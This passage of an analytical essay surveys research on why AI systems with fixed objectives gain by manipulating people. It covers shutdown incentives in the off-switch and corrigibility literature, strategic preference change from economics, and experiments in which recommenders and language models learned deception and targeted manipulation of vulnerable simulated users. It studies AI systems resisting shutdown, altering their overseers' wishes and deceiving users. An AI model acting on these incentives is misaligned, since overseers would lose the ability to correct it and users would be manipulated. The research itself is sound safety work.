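Here δ is the increase in the chance that nobody presses the button, p is the original chance, χ is the reward the AI gives up to manipulate the programmers, v is the normal reward minus χ, and r is the reward for shutting down. For the plan worth 10, this becomes 0.3 × (10 − χ) > 0.7 × χ, which again means that χ must be below 3. The proof applies however the AI manipulates the programmers, whether by holding them back physically, deceiving them or changing what they want.

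Raising r to 10 would remove the motive in this example, since the AI would do equally well either way. If r is above 10, the AI gains by getting people to shut it down, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems that want to shut down and argues that this kind of manipulation is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues believed.

The balance is hard to keep because the value of continuing to run changes with events. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction, devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the shutdown reward so that the AI always expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed. The AI then has no reason to change the overall chance of a press, but it still has reason to influence the circumstances in which the press happens. Suppose that, if it keeps running, it gets 10 if a coin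 lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it now keeps running only when the coin lands heads, and the correction sets the shutdown reward equal to what it expects from running.

The same flaw gives the AI a reason to change people. If it foresees that the programmers would shut it down after an event it rates very highly, it gains by making them less inclined to do so. Soares and colleagues describe this as an incentive to "modify the programmers". So an AI that is indifferent to its own shutdown on average may still have reason to alter its overseers' wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presented a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates. According to the paper, the resulting AI shuts down on command and has no reason to prevent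 people from pressing the shutdown button or to cause them to press it.

### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

In all of these cases the AI knows what it is trying to achieve, so a halt is a loss. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that doesn't know. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking the person, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

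A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops the robot if U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with a probability of 70% and −10 with a probability of 30%. If it acts at once, it expects 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits, the person stops it exactly when acting would do harm, so it expects 7. The earlier plan also had a 30% chance of being halted, and complying also scored 7. But that plan was certainly worth 10, so preventing the halt raised the score to 10. Here, preventing the halt lowers the score to 4, because the person stops only harmful actions.

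Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They also prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child is a poor judge of it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

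Most people are somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. For a person who makes occasional mistakes, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The mean μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done based on its best estimate. E[π′] measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises, which is roughly how good a judge they are. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random.

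A robot that is too uncertain about what people want is of little use to them, and uncertainty may not be enough to make it leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for this but not sufficient. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have reason to disable the switch even when the person is rational, because the person may be deciding with worse information.

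### What is left once θ₀ is known and final

The initial-reward objective removes most of this protection. Its designers estimate θ₀ once, and the AI then treats the estimate as correct. This makes σ² zero in the formula for Δ, so Δ = −|μ| × Pr(C). For the plan worth 10 with a 30% chance of a halt, Δ is −3, which matches the earlier limit of 3 on how much value the AI could give up to influence the person.

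Uncertainty about θ₀ would restore only part of the AI's reason to let Alice switch it off. In the off-switch game, the person who presses the switch is the person whose preferences count. Under initial reward, Alice may press the switch in June, but the AI is scored by what she wanted in January. If she halts the plan because she has come to want something else, that is weak evidence of what she wanted in January. Judged by θ₀, the later Alice is unreliable, much like the toddler, however clearly she is thinking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principles behind the off-switch game: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. An AI with a final θ₀ still aims to satisfy a person's preferences, but only those from one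 moment of their life, and it no longer starts out uncertain about them or learns about them from behaviour.

Soares and colleagues had already warned that an AI can be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine one that maximises people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that systems that learn people's values have reason to obey a shutdown command if the command gives them information about which actions are valuable, and that a programmer's error in the reward model can remove that reason.

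Even an AI that is sure of θ₀ can be wrong about the world, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may know of a danger that the robot has missed. Alice, for example, may halt her diet because it makes her faint. Suppose that a fraction g of her halts happen for this reason, when carrying on would be worth −10 by θ₀, and that the rest come from a change of heart, when carrying on would be worth 10. Preventing a halt is then worth 10 − 20g on average, so an AI that can only prevent all halts or none will leave her alone if g is more than a half. But an AI that can change her wants without dulling her judgement can do better by keeping her committed to the diet and still relying on her to report that she feels faint. Its uncertainty about facts therefore gives it a reason to let her correct its factual mistakes, but no reason to let her change her mind about the diet.

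A mistaken AI can also be hard to correct merely because it is confident. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. The robot watches where the person puts a block and interprets the move as if the person were working alone. At one stage, the person's most informative move raises the probability the robot gives the right shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 1/4, the probability rises to only 0.4, and the robot builds the wrong shape. No move by the person can prevent this if b is below 1/3.

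Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it, so it treats the same move as a much stronger signal. This works for a robot that is too confident but not certain. An AI that takes θ₀ as certain gives every alternative a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no interpretation of Alice's behaviour can raise it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that capable AI systems would resist shutdown as readily as the theory suggests. He discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six assumptions an agent will try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it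 when told to. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will not be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it. One of Thornley's assumptions rules out such care, because it requires the agent to be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, as long as the results are the same.

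Thorstad is concerned with catastrophes, which Alice would condemn in January as much as in June. In such cases, a request to stop is good evidence that the AI should stop, even if it serves θ₀. The request is much weaker evidence when only her wants have changed. His point about respect can still apply, because Alice may have wanted in January to be free to change her mind later. The reward function can express this by giving a low score to any action that defies a request. But both replies apply only after someone has made a request, and Alice won't make one if the AI has kept her from wanting it to stop.

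Her January preferences could also give a low score to manipulation itself. Soares and colleagues reject such penalties because the AI still gains from changing people's minds, and so has reason to search for methods that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They regard this search as dangerous even if the designers expect it to fail.

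## Getting more of what one wanted by wanting something else

Alice means to cook every evening and does so four times in ten. Lapses like hers can give an AI serving a person's initial preferences a reason to change them, but that reason disappears as the person gets better at acting on what they want. The AI can also have reason to change the preferences of someone who makes no mistakes. Philosophers and economists have described people who act rationally on their aims at every step and would still achieve those aims better if they had different ones.

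### When other motives serve an aim better

In Part One of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the self-interest theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim: that their own life go as well as possible. He asks how people fare if they are "never self-denying", meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for them. Some fare badly because they misjudge their situation, like a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often caught. Parfit sets these cases aside because the fault is in the person, not the theory. He focuses on people who never misjudge anything and still do worse than they would with another disposition.

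One of them is a man whose car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he wouldn't pay. He is also bad at lying, so the driver doesn't believe him and he spends the night in the desert. Say getting home is worth 10 to him and the reward would cost him 4. If he were disposed to keep promises even at his own expense, he would end up with 6 instead of 0. He can't just decide to keep this promise, because he knows he would break it once he was home.

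A more violent case draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe within five minutes and threatens to start shooting the man's children if he doesn't. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man obeys, the robber may well kill the whole family, since they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. So the man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them, and when the robber tortures him he begs for more. Threats no longer have any effect on him, and the robber can only flee.

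Kate, a writer, has a milder version of the problem. She thinks that happiness is all that makes a life go well for the person living it, but her strongest desire is to write the best books she can. That desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to keep going until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books. Her work would then bore her, so she is happiest overall when her strongest desire is for something other than happiness.

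Parfit concludes that if such people can acquire the better motives, the self-interest theory implies that they should. He mentions ordinary ways to do this, such as forming habits, changing jobs, reading certain books or having children. Acting on the new motives may still be irrational by the theory's own standard, and he calls this "rational irrationality". The father is right to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still mad. Similarly, a new desire may serve someone's old preferences without being good in any other respect.

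Parfit writes about people who change themselves, and the economists discussed below write mostly about firms and their managers. None considers an AI that changes what its user wants, so applying their results to one is an inference, though a short one. If the father's assistant is scored by how well it serves his initial love for his children, and it has no better way to save them, it will give him the drug. It will also prefer a drug that wears off once the robber has gone.

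Kate's case fits less well because she gains a feeling from her desire, and a DR-MDP puts moods in the cognitive state rather than in the state of the world that θ₀ evaluates. An AI scored by her initial wish for happiness would have reason to keep her devoted to her books only if the designers recorded her happiness as part of the world. The father and the stranded driver, by contrast, gain something outside themselves, because another person reacts to what they are like.

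### An owner who comes to value output

Economists can quantify this kind of gain. In 1985, John Vickers showed that a firm can earn more profit by giving control to a manager who doesn't simply maximise profit, a practice known as strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which contracts competing owners would give their managers.

Suppose that two firms make the same product, and that price less unit cost is 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes q₁ units and the other q₂, the first earns a profit of

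q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

The first firm's most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2, where q₂ is its rival's output, and the rival's is (12 − q₁)/2. If both owners care only about profit, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4 above cost, and each earns 16.

Now suppose that the first owner comes to value output itself, at 3 per unit, and that the rival sees this. She acts as if the 12 in the formula were 15, so her preferred output is (15 − q₂)/2. The rival expects her to make more, which lowers the price, so it makes less. Each output is the best response to the other when she makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The price falls to 3 above cost, but her profit rises to 18 and the rival's falls to 9.

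If she had cared only about profit, announcing that she would make 6 units would not have achieved this. If the rival believed her and made 3, she would earn the most by making only 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. The rival knows this and so would not believe her, which is also why the stranded driver's promise fails. A taste for output avoids this problem because she then wants to make 6.

An AI scored by her original wish for profit can therefore gain 2 by giving her the new taste. It will do so if influencing her loses less than 2 by her original preferences and no other method achieves the same result with a smaller loss.

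An AI can often get the same result without changing the person's preferences. In the economists' models, the owner never stops wanting profit. She hires a manager and pays a bonus of 3 per unit. An AI could draft that contract for her, or make the production decisions itself with the bonus written into its instructions. Her profit would then reach 18 without any change in what she wants, and the AI would gain nothing further by changing it. The argument for delegation is that whoever makes the decisions should want something other than profit, so it gives an AI a reason to change the owner's preferences only if she makes the decisions herself or if rivals would not believe in the contract.

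An owner may also do better by wanting sales less. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, owners pay managers less than the full profit from an extra sale. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegating to managers makes firms that compete on quantity behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that compete on price behave more like colluders. An AI serving the owner of a firm that competes on price would therefore have reason to make her less eager to sell.

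### How often a distortion pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that the example of two firms with convenient numbers is not a special case. In their model, each player has a true payoff, which they actually receive, and a perceived payoff, which they try to maximise. The difference between the two is a "disposition", such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. If θ₀ supplies the true payoff and the person's later cognitive state supplies the perceived one, the model describes someone who acts on new wants while the AI judges the results by the old ones.

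They find that in almost every game, and for almost every family of dispositions, some amount of the disposition raises a player's true payoff. "Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense, so exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare. The useful amount may be negative, which in the case of altruism means spite. If a little altruism helps in a game, a little spite will generally do harm.

The proof separates two effects of a small change in what a player wants. The direct effect comes from the player's own altered behaviour. The player was already doing the best thing available, and payoffs are nearly flat around their maximum, so a slight departure barely lowers the player's payoff. The indirect effect comes from the other player's response. It vanishes only by coincidence, so for small changes it outweighs the direct effect.

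The duopoly shows both effects. If the owner values output at k per unit, her profit is 16 + 4k/3 − 2k²/9 when the rival sees this, and 16 − k²/4 when the rival doesn't and goes on making 4 units.

| Value she places on each unit (k) | Profit if the rival sees her taste | Profit if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 16.38 | 15.98 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.75 |
| 6 | 16 | 7 |

A taste of 0.3 lowers the payoff by about 0.02 if nobody notices it and raises it by 0.38 if the rival does. When the rival notices, the gain is largest at a taste of 3 and falls to zero at 6.

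Heifetz and colleagues prove that under any process in which types with higher true payoffs spread, the population does not settle on pure payoff-maximisers. Their result answers an old argument in economics that competition eliminates firms and people who don't maximise their true payoff. An AI with a fixed score would deliberately choose the tastes for something other than payoff that evolution selects blindly, and it would judge them by the same standard.

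The theorem applies only when players choose from a continuous range of actions, as when a firm sets its output, and their payoffs vary smoothly. Each player must also settle on a definite action that isn't at the edge of the range. When the options are few, such as paying a reward or not paying it, a slight change in what a player wants may alter nothing, and only a large one will help, as with the father, who needed to go completely mad. The main theorem also assumes that each player can see exactly what the other wants.

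### When others cannot see the change

The last assumption matters most. If the rival can't detect the owner's new taste, its output won't depend on whether she has it, and the taste can only lead her away from her most profitable output. Heifetz and colleagues cite several papers that find evolution favours plain payoff-maximisers when preferences are completely hidden. If the owner's taste would be hidden, an AI scored on how well it serves her wish for profit would leave that wish alone.

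People's desires are seldom completely hidden, and Heifetz and colleagues show in an example that a taste for output can survive when it is only partly visible. The example has the same form as the duopoly, except that a number b between −1 and 1 sets how strongly each player's output affects the other's price. Each player sees the other's taste with a random error of up to a fixed size. The taste settles at b²α/(4 + 2b − b²) per unit, where α corresponds to the 12 in the duopoly. With α = 12, this approaches 2.4 as b approaches 1, the value of b in the duopoly.

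How clearly a signal reveals someone's preferences may matter more than how often it appears. Earlier work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals someone's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if it is very rare. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every outcome in which each player would lose by acting differently remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

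Even a perfectly clear signal may bring little gain if it is rare. Suppose the rival sometimes recognises the owner's taste and otherwise assumes she has none, and the owner can tell which has happened. A taste of 3 then raises her profit only if the rival recognises it more than about 53% of the time. Smaller tastes raise profit at lower rates of recognition, but at 10% the best of them adds less than 0.02 to a profit of 16, which almost any cost of influencing her would cancel. The theorem shows that some distortion helps in almost every game, but not that it helps enough to justify an AI's effort.

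Evidence from real firms is mixed, but it suggests that visibility matters. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested a model of this kind on managers' pay and failed to confirm its predictions. In research at the University of Chicago, Bloomfield found that firms that would benefit more from committing to compete aggressively use revenue-based pay more, but only if they credibly disclose executive pay. Rivals also seem to adjust their production in response to disclosed contracts, but Bloomfield found no similar evidence for undisclosed ones. By analogy, an AI that changed an owner's tastes would have reason to publicise the change.

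The AI might instead announce a change in the person's desires that never happened. Parfit raises this possibility about promises, where it may be best to seem trustworthy and break one's word whenever nobody will find out. He rules it out by assuming that people cannot lie convincingly. An AI that writes its user's messages might make that assumption false, and others would then respond to a faked desire as they would to a real one. The motive to change someone's desires in order to influence others is therefore strongest when others can tell what the person wants and the AI can't fake it.

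Rivals can also respond without seeing what the other side wants, by learning from what it does. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who let software compete for them over many rounds. Each program sees only the past actions of all the programs, and adjusts until no single fixed action would have served its user noticeably better. In a duopoly that differs from the one above only in scale, a user gains by telling their own program that production costs less than it does. The program overproduces, the rival's program learns to cut back, and the user's profit rises by an eighth, as it does from 16 to 18. This is the reverse of an AI changing its user, since the user keeps the original aim and the program acts on a false one.

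The result applies only partly to people. A patient owner who wanted only profit could keep making 6 units until her rival adapted. A new taste would help her only if she would otherwise give in to the temptation to cut back to 4.5 units and make 20.25.

The rival's owner may have such an AI too. Kolumbus and Nisan calculate what happens when both users misstate their costs. Converted to the duopoly's numbers, their result is equivalent to each owner valuing output at 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each earned when both owners wanted only profit. But neither AI could do better by leaving its own owner's preferences unchanged, because her profit would then fall to 10.24.

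## What training methods and experiments show

Developers seldom write down an objective such as initial reward. When they train an AI on people's feedback, the timing and source of that feedback determine whose judgement counts. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues work out which objective each of several training methods comes closest to.

### Whose preferences a training method uses

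The developers of Charlie's therapy chatbot first record a user's preferences, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. This method comes close to initial reward, provided that each turn of the conversation counts as one step and that asking about the user's preferences does not change the user.

Inverse reinforcement learning gives a similar result. An algorithm infers a reward function that would explain someone's choices as they perform a task, and developers then train an AI to maximise it over many steps. This comes close to initial reward if performing the task doesn't change the person's cognitive state. A related technique uses the state of people's surroundings when the AI starts work to infer what they want. This matches initial reward less closely, because the surroundings may reflect conflicting wishes from different times.

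Other ways of collecting feedback produce other objectives:

| Training method | When the person judges | Nearest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences first, then train over long simulated conversations | Before the first step | Initial reward |
| Infer preferences from demonstrations, then train over many steps | During the demonstrations | Initial reward |
| Collect a thumbs up or down after every reply and train on the total | At each step | Real-time reward |
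| Collect one rating of the whole conversation | At the end | Final reward |
| Compare single replies, as in standard training from human feedback | After reading the reply | Final or myopic reward |

Final reward scores every step by θ_H, the person's final cognitive state. Myopic reward counts only the next step. Standard training from human feedback resembles both, depending on what counts as a step. A rater reads two complete replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, training resembles final reward, because the rater judges after the last step, when the reply has already affected them. The AI can then gain by flattering the rater or sounding more certain than it should. If the whole reply is a step, training resembles myopic reward, because there is only one step to score. An AI trained this way can still hold a long conversation,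 but it chooses each reply without considering what comes after it.

Such an AI has little reason to change Alice's appetite in order to influence what she eats later, because it takes only one step into account and her meals come after that step. Frightening her gave the AI a better result only when it took at least four evenings into account.

The rater is also often someone other than the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that if outsiders judge recorded conversations, the AI has a direct incentive to influence those outsiders. This may or may not give it a reason to influence the users.

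The mapping depends on three assumptions:

1. What the AI observes reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback. A long viewing history might do this for the user of a video site.
2. People share the same dynamics, so two people in the same cognitive state and the same situation would judge alike and change alike.
3. Training covers the situations and cognitive states that the AI will meet in use, and the learned reward function is accurate across them.

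If all three hold, the learned function is the reward function of some θ, and the training method determines which θ. Real feedback comes from many people in many moods, and the AI often cannot tell them apart, so the learned function is a blend that may match nobody. Carroll and colleagues therefore think their mapping probably makes current methods look better than they are. The blend is still a single fixed reward function, and they argue that an AI maximising any such function may have reason to influence people, unless the function happens to strike the right balance between their conflicting preferences.

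### How common long-horizon training is

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, developers of language models had not yet widely built multi-turn conversations into training from human feedback. Most of that training treats each reply as a single decision. This was a passing remark by specialists, not a survey, and companies may do more than they publish.

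Researchers have been developing simulated users, which longer training would need. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe a growing body of work that finds promise in optimising language models with simulated users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a language model to imitate a particular user. A second model, given that user's history, judges how hard it is to tell the imitation from the user's real messages, and the simulator learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The paper lists training AI assistants as one use for such simulators.

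Some training methods use real users instead. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents one that learns from users' follow-up messages. In about 27% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the user retried a request and included feedback on the previous reply. The method rewrites the reply to follow the feedback and trains the model to prefer the rewritten version. It also summarises each user's lasting preferences from earlier conversations. That summary resembles a record of θ₀, but the feedback concerns one reply at a time and comes after the user has read it. The summary may also include tastes that the user picked up from chatbots.

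Developers can also lengthen an AI's horizon without intending to. Many recommender systems choose one item at a time by predicting a long-term measure, such as whether the user will keep coming back, and their developers regularly retrain the predictor on new results. Carroll and colleagues show that under mild assumptions, this loop is equivalent to reinforcement learning over a long horizon. Choosing the item with the best prediction improves the policy, and retraining the predictor estimates how well the improved policy works. The equivalence requires accurate predictions and a stable environment, and Carroll and colleagues note that real recommenders often have neither. When the equivalence holds, the system comes closer to optimizing real-time reward than initial reward, because its data record what users do after their tastes have changed.

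### Robots with a fixed score

Experiments on robots that influence people mostly use a fixed task reward. Like a reward based on a person's initial preferences, this reward stays the same when the person's desires change, but it is not derived from those preferences. These experiments can therefore test whether a fixed reward leads an AI to influence people, but not whether serving someone's initial preferences does.

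Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, simulated a person steering a robot arm towards a cup. The arm's movement is an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. The person at first prefers to move in a straight line. The designers gave the robot the information that such grasps tend to fail and that it is safer to go above the cup and then straight down. At each step, the robot receives

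r = −C(x, u) − |u − u_H|²

Here x is the arm's position, u is its movement and u_H is the person's command. C is the cost of the movement under the robot's own model of the task. The last term penalises departures from the person's command. If the person came to prefer the route from above, their commands would match the robot's plan and the robot would do better on both terms, even though nothing in the formula rewards a change in the person's preferences.

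The robot learned from 50 demonstrations how simulated people's preferences change, and used this to plan. It intervened strongly at first, which brought the person's preferences closer to its own, and then needed to help less. A comparison robot that planned as if people never changed their minds did too little to shift the person's preferences, kept losing reward because the two disagreed, and eventually carried out the person's commands. The strong early intervention disappeared when the robot did not expect it to change the person's preferences, which indicates that the influence was instrumental.

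The simulated people followed learning rules that the researchers had chosen, so the result shows what a planner will do with people who can be influenced this way, but not how easily real people can be influenced. The robot also served its own standard rather than the person's, and the researchers assumed that standard was correct. But Tian and colleagues note that one could treat the simulated person's reward as constant and say that only their subgoals changed. On that reading, the person wanted the cup all along, and the robot helped them get it by changing how they wanted to get it.

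In their experiment with real people, Tian and colleagues studied beliefs about a robot. Ten participants used hand gestures to guide a real robot arm around four points on a table, while software made the arm drift to one side. In one condition, the robot exaggerated the drift early on so that participants would learn to correct for it. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones than when the robot left them to learn alone. The researchers could not directly observe what participants believed about the arm, so they used this measure as a stand-in. Each participant had three runs of about a minute in each condition. The experiment therefore gives indirect evidence of a short-term change in belief, and no evidence about desire.

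In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested an AI with ten people in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained the AI only on recordings of pairs of people playing, then gave it goals that its partners did not share. In some kitchens, the AI earned double for a soup made only of tomatoes, while its partner, playing by the standard rules, had no reason to prefer tomatoes to onions. In one game, the AI blocked the onions until its partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. Carroll and colleagues' imaginary robot blocks a player in a similar way, but to stop the player's tastes from changing.

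In another kitchen, the AI earned double when its partner delivered the soup. It put a plate on a counter near the partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. None of the recorded pairs had done this. The AI had combined events from different games, such as one player leaving a plate on a counter and another picking up a plate that happened to be nearby.

For each kitchen and training method, Hong and colleagues recorded 30 games of 400 steps. In the tomato games with real partners, the version that tracked its partner's strategy scored higher than the alternatives. When they paired the AIs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, so the advantage depended on having a partner who could respond.

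The AI and its partner also earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that partners had changed their strategy, although practice could also have raised the score. A "strategy" here is a set of numbers that a neural network infers from recent moves. A player may head for the tomatoes because the way to the onions keeps being blocked, not because they like tomatoes any better. The study measured behaviour within short games, not what the players wanted.

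### When people learn to resist

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, report that with existing methods, people learned within 12 encounters to disregard a robot's attempts to influence them. They then built robots that take this learning into account.

In one experiment, 20 participants drove a simulated car alongside a robot car. They earned points for making progress, while the robot car earned reward for slowing them down on a highway or for crossing an intersection ahead of them. Each participant completed 180 trials, 60 with each of three control methods. All three methods worked at first, but by the end drivers had found ways around two of them, including one that added random noise to the robot's movements. The third method, which modelled how drivers adapt, still influenced them. Participants found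 it harder to predict than the others and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

In another experiment, 11 participants crossed the path of a drone 25 times with each of two control methods. One method kept them uncertain about how close they could come before the drone gave way. With that method, the drone spent significantly less time backing away from people.

Both robots pursued goals that conflicted with the participants' goals, so neither experiment tests an AI that serves the person it influences. The researchers measured movement and, in the driving experiment, answers to two survey questions about predictability and behaviour. The drivers' desires probably did not change much. Many slowed down at first but found ways to pass once they understood the robot car, which suggests they had wanted to get ahead throughout.

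An AI with a fixed score might therefore get more lasting results by changing what people want than by outmanoeuvring them, because people who want the new behaviour have no reason to look for a way around it. None of these robots tried this, so this is an inference from how quickly the other forms of influence failed.

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that changes in behaviour and in desire are hard to separate. People often form preferences from what they have already done, so a robot that changes someone's behaviour may change their tastes as well. They conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences. That conclusion is too strong, as the behaviour of the drivers who went back to passing the robot car suggests. The paper is a position statement with no experiment of its own, but it cites evidence that machines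 can sway people. In one experiment, participants changed their answers to match those of a group of robots, and in another, people were more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a tablet computer. Neither result shows that the participants wanted anything different afterwards.

### Recommender systems in simulation

Researchers cannot observe a real person's preferences directly, but they can observe a simulated user's at every step. In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues represented a user's tastes as an angle. An item earns more engagement the closer its angle is to the user's. Users choose items they like, with some randomness, and their tastes gradually shift towards whatever they expect the system to offer.

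The simulated users started with tastes near 130°. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes toward those angles. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this set-up to bring out this incentive, and that not every real setting would have it.

They trained some recommenders only on engagement as judged by users' current tastes. For others, they added two terms with the same weight. One judged the chosen items by the user's initial tastes, and the other by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. Only a third of this penalised objective was therefore initial reward. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 runs:

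| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement only, long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised, one step ahead | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Penalised, long horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, but its choices had no value when judged by their initial tastes. It had shifted most users' tastes into the same narrow range. The penalised version kept users' tastes closer to their initial ones and to those they would have developed with random recommendations.

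An AI that maximises initial reward would plausibly keep tastes still in this simulation, because users choose the items themselves, and a user who still has their initial tastes will usually pick what those tastes favour. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising for initial tastes alone would produce a system that actively tries to hold preferences in place. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train a recommender to optimise for initial tastes alone.

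The penalised long-horizon recommender also scored higher by users' initial tastes than by their current ones, so their tastes had changed somewhat. The total scores don't show whether the recommender gained anything from that change. Researchers could test this by training the same system on users whose tastes cannot change and checking whether it recommends different items.

Real developers would have to estimate users' tastes from their clicks. Carroll and colleagues tested this approach by building a model of users from recorded choices, without giving it the true rules for how tastes change. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. It estimated that the long-horizon, engagement-only recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' initial tastes, but the true score was −0.08.

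Farquhar and colleagues used a different simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earned one point for each click, satisfied users became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. A population of recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. In one variant, the researchers ranked the recommenders by calculating how users would have clicked with their starting preferences.

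This variant is stricter than initial reward, which uses users' starting preferences only to judge the value of their clicks. The variant also uses those preferences to determine what users click, so the simulation cannot test whether initial reward creates a motive to change what users do.

Over 100 runs, the variant slowed the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary training and reduced accuracy only slightly. Preferences still changed, and even a recommender that chose at random changed them a little. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics. Selection no longer rewarded changes in preferences, so the remaining change was a side effect.

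### Language models and simulated users

The strongest evidence that language models learn to manipulate people comes from models trained for a different objective, user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get it through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these methods, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

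In this experiment, the user who has been influenced also does the scoring, so the objective is closer to real-time or final reward. Initial reward would remove the gain from influencing the scorer. The experiment is still relevant to a fixed score because it shows that training can produce selective influence without anyone asking for it. An AI serving initial preferences would also gain most by influencing only those users whose later behaviour it can improve. But the experiment measured what the models did to simulated users, not how real people's desires would change.

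Simulated users may also react differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares language models' conversations with both. The models were more sycophantic than the real users, and when either side became more sycophantic, the other tended to as well. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first response onwards, and when they became more so, the models became less sycophantic. Simulated users also sought a closer relationship with the model however it responded, while real users were less inclined to seek one than the models were.

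An AI trained on such simulations might learn forms of influence that fail with real people, or miss others that would work. *UserLM-R1* (2026), by contrast, aims for simulated users that are hard to influence, and tests them against an agent that uses false urgency, appeals to sunk costs and other tricks to make them give up their original goals or accept a poor deal. If developers trained an assistant only with users like these, it would have little chance to learn that changing someone's goals can increase its reward, but the developers would rarely see how it behaves with people who give in more easily.

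### Measuring preferences before and after

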